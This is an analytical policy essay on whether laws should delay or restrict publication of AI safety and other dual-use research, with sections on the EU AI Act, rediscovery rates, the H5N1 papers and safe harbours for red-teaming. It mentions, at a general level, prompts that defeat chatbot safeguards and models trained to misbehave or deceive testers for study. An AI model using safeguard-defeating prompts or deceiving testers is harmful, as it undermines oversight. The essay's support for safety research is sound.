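The order affected research even though it did not forbid anyone to publish a paper. Outside scientists can't test a model that its developer has switched off, and for two weeks Anthropic's foreign staff needed a license to work with its most capable models. The fundamental research exclusion would have helped them little, because it protects results that researchers intend to publish, and Anthropic had no plan to publish the models themselves. The episode also gives companies a reason to be wary of outside testing. Soon after Amazon found a weakness in a safeguard, its partner lost the use of two products.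 Stamos thought Amazon had done nothing wrong, but a company that saw this might write stricter confidentiality terms into its next testing contract.

### Releasing code and models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts scientific research, but the exemption may end when researchers share what they have built. Wernick and Meding (2026) make this case in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*. Their argument depends on the wording of several exemptions.

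- The exemption for science covers AI systems and models that people develop and "put into service" solely for research. Wernick and Meding read this as covering use within a laboratory or by a direct collaborator, but not release to the public.
- A separate exemption for research and development applies only until someone places the system or model on the market.
- The exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to uses the act treats as high-risk, such as hiring or policing. Open-source general-purpose models get only partial relief, and the most powerful ones get less.

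Under the act, a model can count as placed on the market even if its developer doesn't charge for it. Uploading a model to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face might therefore count, and so might putting a demonstration on a website. NeurIPS encourages authors to share their code and models, so researchers who follow its advice could make their work subject to the act. ICML's ethics rules require authors to comply with the act.

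Europe's rules on AI systems could have serious consequences for a small laboratory. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document its design and data, and maintain those records for as long as the system is in use. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking some of these rules and €35 million for supplying a prohibited system. Researchers based elsewhere may also have to comply if they make a system available in Europe.

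The argument is weakest on the act's definition of making something available on the market, which requires a "commercial activity". In its guide to product law, the European Commission excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists, and considers how regularly and why someone supplies a product. A university group that uploads one model with one paper looks much more like an occasional supplier than a business. Wernick and Meding reply that the act is meant to protect people's rights as well as their safety, and that it covers public bodies, so "commercial" should include professional work in general. That reading is possible, but it is much broader than the word's usual meaning. The argument is stronger for research teams at companies, whose publications are harder to separate from the business.

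Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely target for enforcement. They worry more about university lawyers, who may advise against releasing a model because nobody can tell them it is safe. They think the act will more likely than not influence research, partly because European privacy law did so over several years. In late 2025 the Commission recognised the need for guidelines on the research exemptions, though mainly because of medical AI. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, authors can reduce the risk by releasing a model without the interface that turns it into a usable system, or by stating that it is for research only. Neither step is certain to work, and a general-purpose model labelled research-only could lose its open-source status.

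A paper published without software is neither an AI system nor a model, so it raises none of these problems. The same is true of many safety findings, such as a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard. But some researchers train a model to misbehave so that others can study how the fault arises and how to detect it. Their readers need the model itself, and publishing only the paper on a lawyer's advice would make the finding much harder to check.

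## Would delaying publication prevent harm?

Even if a court would accept a delay, the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. It keeps a finding from attackers until one of them discovers it independently, but it also keeps the finding from defenders who would have learned of it from the paper.

Suppose publication is delayed by *T* months and an attacker would find the result independently after *R* months. The delay prevents misuse for *R* or *T* months, whichever is shorter, but defenders go without the result for all *T* months. In an invented example, misuse causes 10 units of harm a month, the missing defence causes 4 units a month, and the delay lasts 6 months. The missing defence causes 4 × 6 = 24 units of harm in total, regardless of what attackers do.

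- If *R* is 12 months, the delay prevents 10 × 6 = 60 units of misuse, a net gain of 36.
- If *R* is 1 month, it prevents only 10 units, a net loss of 14.
- The delay breaks even when *R* is 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 months.

The secret has to last for at least 40% of the delay, because lacking the defence causes 40% as much harm per month as the misuse. If lacking the defence causes more harm than the misuse, no value of *R* makes the delay worthwhile.

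Nobody knows *R* in advance, and using its average can mislead. If *R* is equally likely to be 1 month or 12, the average of 6.5 months gives a net gain of 36. But the expected gain is 11, because half the time the delay does more harm than good.

The example also leaves out private notice to defenders, doubt about whether anyone would misuse the finding, and the option of publishing a redacted paper. Each would change the break-even point.

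| Change to the invented example | The delay pays if *R* is longer than |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 months |
| Private notice cuts the cost of missing defence from 4 units a month to 1 | 0.6 months |
| A redacted paper gives defenders half the benefit and attackers nothing | 1.2 months |
| There is only a 50% chance that anyone would misuse the finding | 4.8 months |
| There is only a 25% chance that anyone would misuse the finding | It never pays |

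Two further assumptions make delay look worse in this calculation. The first is that the next person to find the result is an attacker who keeps it secret. If another researcher published it after a month instead, defenders would get it too, and the delay would produce a net gain of 6 units rather than a loss of 14. The second is that nobody fixes the fault during the delay. If the company fixes it before the paper comes out, publication may do little harm.

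### How soon someone else finds the same result

Recent AI work in mathematics and computer science suggests *R* can be close to zero. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI says its model refuted it on October 16, 2026, and that a computer check followed the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic also dates its own model's nearly identical proof to October 16, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read. OpenAI published it on October 26, and Anthropic announced its own proof within hours.

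If OpenAI had waited six months to publish, Anthropic would have known the result the whole time. That might not matter if Anthropic had also kept it secret, as both companies are doing with the cryptographic weaknesses they found separately. *R* would then depend on when a third group found the result. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) links to simpler proofs that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted within two days of the announcement. But they were following up a published result, so their speed doesn't show how long they would have needed to find it themselves.

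In November the same two companies published proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, about four hours apart. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. A company with a finished result may rush it out when a rival publishes, so the discoveries may have been further apart than the publications. But neither company is likely to have produced a paper and a machine-checkable proof in four hours, so both almost certainly had the result before either published.

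Academic teams can finish just as close together. In July 2026, two teams submitted papers 3 hours and 18 minutes apart that proved the same result in quantum cryptography. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that a member of each team had heard the question at the same talk earlier that month, and that both teams used OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. One of the researchers, Seyoon Ragavan, had tried the problem a couple of years earlier without success. Another, Prabhanjan Ananth, had been preparing himself for such a coincidence because everybody had access to the same model.

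Because of the shared talk and model, this is weak evidence about how often unconnected groups make the same discovery. But attackers can also attend talks and subscribe to models. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) worry that research methods will become less varied as many groups consult the same models. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but if it is right, *R* will tend to shrink.

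Rumours may further shorten the time a result stays secret, because a rival who hears that a problem has a solution has more reason to spend money looking for it. The night before OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the mathematician Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had a result on the related Euler equations. Scientific American covers the ensuing dispute over whether the two efforts were independent. OpenAI denies that the other work influenced its own.

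*R* may be longer when a finding requires a model that outsiders can't use. Ramamohan Paturi, who co-proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, made a similar point in an AFP interview published in The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, saying that releasing a proof doesn't give everyone the tools that produced it. If Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, as ChinaTalk estimates, a finding that requires the newest American model might stay out of their reach for about that long. In the invented example, that would be long enough for the delay to have its full benefit.

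### Evidence from software flaws

Researchers have measured rediscovery most directly in software, where it seemed uncommon before AI systems could search for flaws well. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in one private stockpile each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using public records of more than 4,300 flaws, put the yearly figure at 15% to 20%. Even at 20%, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within six months is about one in ten.

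Tests in 2026 suggest that AI has raised these odds, though unevenly. *HoF-Bench* (2026) used 95 publicly disclosed flaws that the security company AISLE attributed to its AI systems. Other models could find most of them again, but no single run found most of them. Repeated scans helped, and dividing the scans among different models helped more, because each model missed different flaws. However, the test gave the models the faulty files, whereas an attacker would have to search a whole program for them.

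*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) suggests the opposite. In May, researchers gave three other models three attempts to find each of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. The sample is small, and stronger models have appeared since. The result is consistent with a leading model's discoveries staying hard to repeat for some months, until other models catch up.

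*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a larger test on the core of Windows, had mixed results. One set of runs produced 324 reports of 125 distinct unrepaired flaws, so each flaw was reported about 2.6 times on average. But in the main experiment the models found only 58 of 228 flaws for which repairs already existed, so a person or a different tool may find flaws that all the models miss.

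The same experiment gives some evidence about *R* in months. The models searched a version of Windows nine months older than the September 2026 update, and 110 of their 248 findings still crashed the updated version. Either nobody had reported those faults to Microsoft, or Microsoft had not yet fixed them. An attacker who had found one would not have reported it, so even good data on reported flaws can't fully answer the question.

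### What the history of science adds

Software flaws may be unusually easy to rediscover, since everybody searches the same code. Studies of scientific breakthroughs cover a wider range of findings. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most discoveries are "multiples", meaning that several people reach them independently. He had only 264 cases, but Dean Simonton later studied multiples using 1,434.

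In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) looked for multiples automatically. They took 12,564 influential papers that had largely replaced an earlier work in later citations, and grouped those that had replaced the same work. They concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples. A few earlier works had many successors, which Merton's mathematical model had not predicted.

This method can count papers that were not independent. One of its examples is the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick published it in the same 1953 issue of *Nature* as a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but they had already seen Franklin's X-ray data. A related study, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), checked 80 papers by hand and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 of those were independent. In the other 30, the same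 authors had spread a discovery over several publications.

Li and colleagues also don't measure how much time separated the discoveries, which determines whether a delay would have worked. Two groups reaching the same result five years apart would support Merton's theory, but a six-month publication delay would still have kept the result from the slower group for the full six months. Their example of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing is more worrying for supporters of delay because the gap was so short. Church published his proof that some mathematical problems have no general method of solution in the spring of 1936, and Turing submitted his own in late May.

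### How much time defenders need

A delay should ideally be just long enough for defenders to finish their work, which often takes a few weeks for well-maintained software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how AI systems search for software flaws, reports that Google took a median of 50 days to fix Chrome flaws reported by outsiders between 2020 and 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. It fixed those credited to an AI system in 16 to 26 days. Of 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, maintainers fixed 351.

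Chrome's developers get the report on the first day, and most users can do little until a fix is released, so secrecy hinders defenders very little. In the example, private notice reduces the harm from missing defence to well below 1 unit a month. A six-week delay is then worthwhile even if an attacker finds the flaw after one or two weeks.

Attackers may find a flaw quickly, which is a reason to keep the delay short. If an attacker finds the flaw after two weeks and the company takes the full 90 days that Project Zero allows to fix it, users are exposed for about 11 weeks without a warning. Some of them could have switched off the faulty feature if they had known.

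In biology, defences can take years to develop. Shea (2006), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, recounts how Australian researchers working on rodent fertility accidentally made a mousepox virus that could infect vaccinated mice. Critics objected to the paper because the technique might help someone make a weapon. In 2003 Mark Buller of Saint Louis University repeated the experiment as part of US government-funded research into treatments. A six-month delay would have been too short to develop a treatment, and it might have postponed work like Buller's.

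### The bird flu papers

The best-documented attempt to restrict publication on safety grounds involved two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The groups used different methods and submitted their papers at about the same time, so *R* was already close to zero for a first-rate laboratory, though it could have been many years for a terrorist without one.

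In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of two bird flu studies but omit the details needed to repeat the work. According to *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, the recommendation was lawful, but a legal order to do the same would usually have been unconstitutional. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the missing details were supposed to get them privately. This would have kept most of the studies' value for defending against the virus, but officials could not set up a workable system for sharing the details in time.

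In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. At the end of March, the board examined revised manuscripts and reversed its position, backing publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board had also heard more about how the results could help people monitor wild strains for dangerous mutations. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

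The restriction delayed the papers by roughly half a year. The delay led to clearer papers and a better-informed decision, but no new vaccine or treatment. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper since, which suggests that full publication was less dangerous than the board first feared. This doesn't prove the papers were safe, because a rare disaster may not have happened yet. No one has shown how much public health laboratories lost by waiting for the list of mutations.

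The Dutch government separately told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his manuscript to *Science*, under European rules on dual-use exports, which cover civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. He applied under protest and received the license within days, in April 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement. A court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013, holding that the exemption for basic scientific research didn't apply because the work had a practical aim. In 2015 an appeals court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, because the center had no remaining interest in the case once it had the license. These rules can therefore operate as pre-publication review, but no higher Dutch court has decided whether they should be used that way.

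### What US biology policy controls

American officials concluded from the episode that a finished manuscript is a bad place to start a review, because by then the experiment is over, the researchers want credit, and several people know the result. On the day the board began its second review, the government issued a policy for federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Agencies had to look for seven kinds of risky experiment, such as making a germ more contagious, and agree with the researchers on how to reduce the risk. If that failed, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or end the grant. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions much of the job of identifying such projects.

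Later measures also focused on experiments. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect a year later.

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed an order on dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a germ or toxin more harmful or contagious. The order stopped federal funding for such work in countries of concern, including China, and paused funding for it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and they missed that deadline. The order also asked for a plan to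 oversee research without federal funding, which the earlier policies mostly did not cover.

It is unclear whether a complete replacement was in force in December 2026. One related part of the programme had advanced. By late November the US had a national policy on screening orders for nucleic acids, the material of genes, according to *AI #196* in the newsletter thezvi.

These policies rely mainly on funding and intervene before the dangerous knowledge exists. None of them created a general requirement to clear biology papers. Intervening early avoids the problem of *R* for the group under review, though not for foreign or privately funded groups doing the same experiment. This approach would be harder to copy in AI. Altering a flu virus requires a grant, a secure building and months of work, which give a reviewer time to notice. A researcher can take just an afternoon to discover a prompt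 that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, and can do so without having planned to.

### Publishing the paper and restricting the data

A recent experiment in partial publication also concerned the screening of genetic orders. Shea describes how researchers in New York State built working poliovirus in 2002 from genetic material they had ordered by mail. Many DNA sellers now check orders against known dangerous sequences. But AI tools can redesign a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar, and the redesigned protein may still work.

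Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern, then tested on computers, without making any of the toxins, whether DNA screening software would flag them (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, October 2025). The software missed many of the variants. The team privately told the software's makers and DNA suppliers, and worked with them on a fix. The improved software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

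The paper is public, but some of its data and code are not. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds them and checks who applicants are and what they plan to do. Conditions are stricter for more hazardous material. *Science* agreed to this tiered access in place of its usual requirement that authors share their data. In 2012 there was no system for giving the details to people who needed them, but this one was in place before the paper appeared.

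In this example, the arrangement has only minor drawbacks. DNA suppliers had a fix before publication, other scientists can apply to check the work, and the public can read that the weakness existed. It is less certain how much misuse the arrangement prevents. The team used openly available design tools, so a skilled attacker could make similar variants without applying to anyone. The restriction probably does most to stop less skilled people, who would otherwise get a ready-made list. It also depends on the nonprofit judging applicants well for years, and a student at an obscure university may find it harder to get approved than a well-connected researcher.

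### Where delay is likely to help

Delaying publication is most likely to prevent harm when a company can repair the fault within weeks and is told about it privately at the start. A prompt that bypasses only one company's chatbot safeguards meets both conditions, so even an *R* of a few weeks may be enough. Delay loses most of its benefit if the prompt also works on downloaded models that nobody can update.

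Detailed biological methods can justify a longer restriction, because a single misuse could kill a great many people and most would-be attackers couldn't soon work out the methods themselves. This is a reason to withhold the methods from publication and share them in tiers, but it is little reason to withhold the news that a danger exists, because governments need to know about it to prepare.

Delaying publication is usually a mistake when a finding is useful mainly as a warning, like the failure rate of a chatbot's safeguards. The delay holds back defences, and this does more harm than the misuse would, no matter how long the finding would have stayed secret. The same is probably true of most evidence that a model deceives its testers, unless the paper includes a method for making models better at deceiving people.

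The calculation is hardest for general advances, such as a cheaper way to train models. Defenders have nothing to repair, and the events of October and November suggest that leading companies often reach the same results together. People who fear superintelligence would count each month of slower progress as a benefit in itself. But delaying publication would slow progress only if *R* were long among the few companies best placed to build superintelligence, and the evidence for a short *R* is strongest for those companies.

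Better records could settle some of these cases. Companies that pay outsiders for reporting flaws already receive duplicate reports, and could publish the time between the first report of each flaw and the second. AI companies could do the same for prompts that defeat their safeguards. For discoveries they want to keep secret, they could post a one-way hash of the paper on the day they finish it. Once they published the paper, anyone could check the date and calculate how far behind the next group was.

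The value of early notice to defenders can also be measured. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies companies inside and outside Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos. It uses the time between the day a company reserves a public identifier for a flaw and the day the flaw becomes public. The company knew about the flaw for at least that long before its customers did. Comparing those dates with the date of the first recorded attack on each flaw would indicate how often attacks began before the flaw became public and how often they began afterwards.

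## Would the rules deter safety research?

Estimates of what a delay achieves assume that researchers still do the work and publish it once the delay ends. But a rule could also lead them to study something else, abandon a finished paper or leave out its most useful part. Some of this deterrence is intended, such as stopping a careless author from posting a working attack on a hospital. Opponents worry that the same rule would also stop safety warnings by accident.

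### How a finding gets lost

A rule can reduce safety disclosure in at least five ways. In the table, the finding is a way past a chatbot's safeguards.

| Effect | What might happen | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|
| Work never begun | A student reads the rule and chooses another topic | Usually none, unless somebody asks the student |
| Work finished but unpublished | A team confirms the failure, then shelves the paper | Private notes and drafts |
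| Findings softened | The authors remove the product's name, or describe a frequent failure as occasional | Differences between the draft and the published paper |
| Delay | The paper appears four months after the authors finish it | The dates on drafts and notices |
| Anonymous or foreign publication | An engineer posts the finding without a name, or a co-author abroad publishes it | The finding itself, though readers may not know whom to ask about it |

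Counting published papers would miss most of the deterrent effect. A student who is deterred from one topic may still publish on another, and a softened paper counts as much as a frank one. Researchers may also stop studying products whose owners might object and choose ones whose owners won't. The number of papers then stays the same while the most widely used products get less scrutiny.

### Legal threats in computer security

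The best measurements of deterrence come from people who look for flaws in other companies' software. In the United States, a company can threaten them under hacking law, contract law or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted work. In 2001, researchers at Princeton withdrew an accepted paper on copy protection after a threat from the music industry, then presented it at another conference four months later.

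Lobbyists for software companies used to dismiss such cases as anecdotes, so Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues ran two studies for *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). In the first, two academics and two independent researchers asked 75 companies for permission to test a product, such as a printer or a smart toy. Only 36 replied, and 15 agreed. Excluding requests that may not have arrived and exchanges the team broke off, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20.

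Twelve of the 15 companies that agreed to researchers' requests wanted advance warning of the results, and four wanted editorial control over the published report. A researcher who asks a company for permission may therefore give it the power to block publication. Recruiting researchers to send the requests was also hard. Three agreed and then withdrew, two of them because they feared that companies would retaliate.

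For the second study, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people who had taken part in security mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 gave usable answers.

- 49% had feared legal action over their research.
- 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular product.
- About a quarter had dropped or changed a project because they feared legal action.
- 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had faced a lawsuit.

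Respondents' comments describe most of the effects in the table. One person "sat on a vuln for a decade" and another destroyed their notes. A third had to remove a product's name, and several published anonymously. Threats sometimes backfired, and one respondent did "the exact opposite" of keeping quiet.

The survey's results cover only 8% of the people invited, and those with a grievance had more reason to answer. If nobody who ignored the survey had ever received a threat, the share of invitees who had been threatened would be under 2%, not 22%. The survey could also understate the problem, because anyone driven out of the field by a threat by 2014 would not have been invited. Its findings may not apply to a clear notice rule, because it measured fear of lawsuits, which a careful researcher can't rule out, while a researcher under such a rule could avoid the penalty by sending a form.

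### China's rule on software flaws

China's rules on software flaws restrict publication directly. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), since September 2021 a company that learns of a flaw in its product has had to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw until a repair is available, however long that takes, unless they coordinate with the company and the ministry. They also may not exaggerate how serious the flaw is or release code that exploits it.

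The ministry must share the reports with the police and with China's national response centre for computer emergencies, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, a spy agency. When the government announced the rules, the disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris warned that Western companies might receive a Chinese researcher's report and then have to hand it to the ministry. She called this a "backdoor" to the Chinese government, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

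The best-known penalty came within months. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free and widely used software component, to its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation. In December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told it about the flaw promptly. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes Chen's disclosure as good practice. It is unclear whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a clause in its contract with the company.

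Scott and colleagues also looked for a wider effect. Software suppliers usually credit whoever reported a flaw when they announce the fix, so the team collected about 24,000 records from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5. They checked whether credits to Chinese organisations fell in July 2020, when a draft of the rules became public, in July 2021, when the government published them, or in September 2021, when they took effect.

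Apple and VMware showed no significant change in credits to Chinese companies, and F5 had credited none. Red Hat's credits to Chinese companies had fallen in 2017, too early for the rules to be the cause. Microsoft's fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. Based on a statistical model, they were 61% lower than expected from earlier trends.

Most of the drop came from one company, Qihoo 360, which had earned 691 of Microsoft's 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020 and earned 11 afterwards. The US Commerce Department had put it on a list of restricted trading partners on June 5, 2020, so American sanctions are a likelier cause than a chilling effect from a Chinese draft. Credits to unidentified sources rose by a similar amount for about five months, possibly because Microsoft went on repairing flaws that Qihoo 360 had already reported, without naming the company.

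The data ended less than a year after the rules took effect, and a flaw can take months to appear in an announcement. Later evidence is more worrying. Cary and Del Rosso found that a public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations, listed a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but ten in 2022. They suspect the ministry was not passing reports to the manufacturers, because the database would have published the flaws once repairs were ready. One foreign manufacturer told them it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry while receiving far fewer reports from China than before.

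Chinese researchers probably didn't stop working. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership terms of a database run by the Ministry of State Security that the database's partner companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and must supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Most likely, people kept finding flaws, but fewer of the findings reached those who could repair them. A survey that asked only whether researchers had given up projects would miss that change.

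Sending the notices to a civilian coordinator might avoid the worst of this. But any rule that requires researchers to notify an agency could penalise them for telling the software's maintainer first, as Alibaba Cloud did, even though that is usually the right choice in an emergency.

### Europe's reporting duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that look after open-source software must also report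 to the extent that they help develop the products.

Independent researchers have no duty to report under these provisions. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a newly discovered flaw does not require a notice if there is no evidence that anyone has used it maliciously. Most research papers on flaws would therefore not require one.

Dozens of security specialists still objected to the draft law in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers, that governments might use it for surveillance, and that researchers would become less willing to report flaws to manufacturers. The last fear is plausible when a researcher sends a manufacturer evidence that attacks have begun, because this may start the 24-hour clock, and officials then learn of a flaw that nobody has repaired. The final law lets a national team delay passing a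 notice to its counterparts in some circumstances, which the European Commission has set out in separate rules, but the first team still receives the notice.

The duties were less than three months old in early December, too soon to measure any effect on research. Markovic (2026) writes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform did not accept voluntary reports at launch, so researchers could not use it themselves.

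### Controls on dangerous pathogens

Biology offers a longer-term comparison. In 2001 and 2002, two US laws restricted who could work with dangerous germs and added many procedural steps. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* describes how Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues compared papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus from before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium, as a control.

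The field grew after 2002, with more authors, papers, newcomers, and collaborations between institutions. But each paper cost two to five times as much in research funding as before, and authors came and went faster than in the *Klebsiella* field. American and foreign scientists also wrote fewer anthrax papers together, though only in work that did not require live, virulent bacteria. Since the strictest controls applied to possessing the germs, researchers may have been more cautious than the law required.

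Changes in funding make these results hard to interpret. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* points out that the government increased funding for this research while it tightened the rules. The extra money could have hidden a deterrent effect on the number of papers. It could also have raised the cost per paper even if the rules had no effect, since a sudden increase pays for buildings and equipment as well as experiments. A comparison with a control organism that didn't get the same increase can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the funding.

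Some of the delay is easier to trace to the new procedures. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, US Army researcher Hensley said she had waited about a month for access to a top-security laboratory in 1998. By the time of the study, newcomers waited six to nine months even to start training in a less secure one. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample.

These rules governed the handling of germs, not the publication of papers. Many of their burdens would have no equivalent in AI research, which requires no samples and often no special laboratory. But researchers would still have to wait for clearance, and the wait can discourage them even if the reviewer eventually approves every paper.

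### Testing AI products without permission

For AI, most of the evidence concerns access. People who test a commercial chatbot usually need an account, and the company can close it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of the leading products forbade much of what safety testers do, including getting past safeguards. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, the artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator produced close copies of existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, which cost him hundreds of dollars.

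Longpre and colleagues report several effects on research:

- Some testers delayed their work or limited its scope, because losing an account would also stop their other projects.
- Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, since they didn't know what they could safely publish.
- Some chose milder attacks over more serious ones, or tested text when images might have been more revealing.
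- Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account that anyone could close.

The list comes from informal conversations among the team and their colleagues, not from a survey, so it can't show how common each effect was. The team also wanted to change company policy, and Southen was one of its members. They acknowledge that their sample left out anyone whom the risks had deterred altogether. The suspensions are good evidence that testers risked losing their accounts in 2024, but not that most testers gave up any research.

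The law adds uncertainty because a company might claim that an unusual prompt amounts to unauthorised access under US hacking law, or that defeating a safeguard breaks the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Researchers asked for a DMCA exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, on advice that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. If that is right, changing copyright law would help researchers less than changing the companies' terms.

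Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer a legal and a technical safe harbour to people who test their systems in good faith. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue these testers. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an independent review or an appeal if it did. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, although Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time allowed them to be.

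In return, testers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. This is advance notice with a waiting period, so the researchers who complained most about chilling effects were willing to give notice if they got protection for it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) presented the idea to policymakers and noted that Congress had encouraged such protections for security research but not for AI safety research.

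Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although its exact scope stayed unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, published standard terms for AI (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts them promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some of its restrictive terms, and to support researchers sued by someone else. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists attempts to bypass safety measures as a covered activity.

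HackerOne's terms apply only if a company opts in, and only to systems that the company owns or controls. The announcement named no company that had opted in. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that does not show that Anthropic had accepted the terms. The announcement also made no promise about account suspensions, the penalty that testers had actually faced.

### When rules protect researchers

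Supporters of notice rules can also cite some of this evidence, because many of the testers' problems came from having no clear rule. Longpre and colleagues found wide disagreement about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to include the prompts. If a statute said that 30 days' notice was enough, researchers would not have to guess, and those who complied would be harder to portray as criminals.

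Security research has moved in this direction. Many companies now publish a policy on how to report flaws, and some pay for reports. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. In the 2017 study, companies with a public policy were more likely to permit testing and less likely to refuse, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Those companies may also have been friendlier to researchers before they wrote a policy.

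One counterargument is that security researchers benefited from promises not to sue or prosecute them, not from the duty to give notice. Conditions on reporting can also discourage it. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordinator at Carnegie Mellon, urges companies not to demand secrecy agreements from people who report flaws, because many would rather not report than sign one. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that some researchers interviewed withheld disclosure altogether to manage their risks, while others went through intermediaries.

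The reply is right that the protection came from promises of immunity, but a legislature could write the same promises into a notice rule, which could then plausibly increase safety disclosure. This would be harder to achieve with a review rule that lets the reviewer block publication, because immunity is of little use to an author who can't publish.

### How to measure the effect on AI papers

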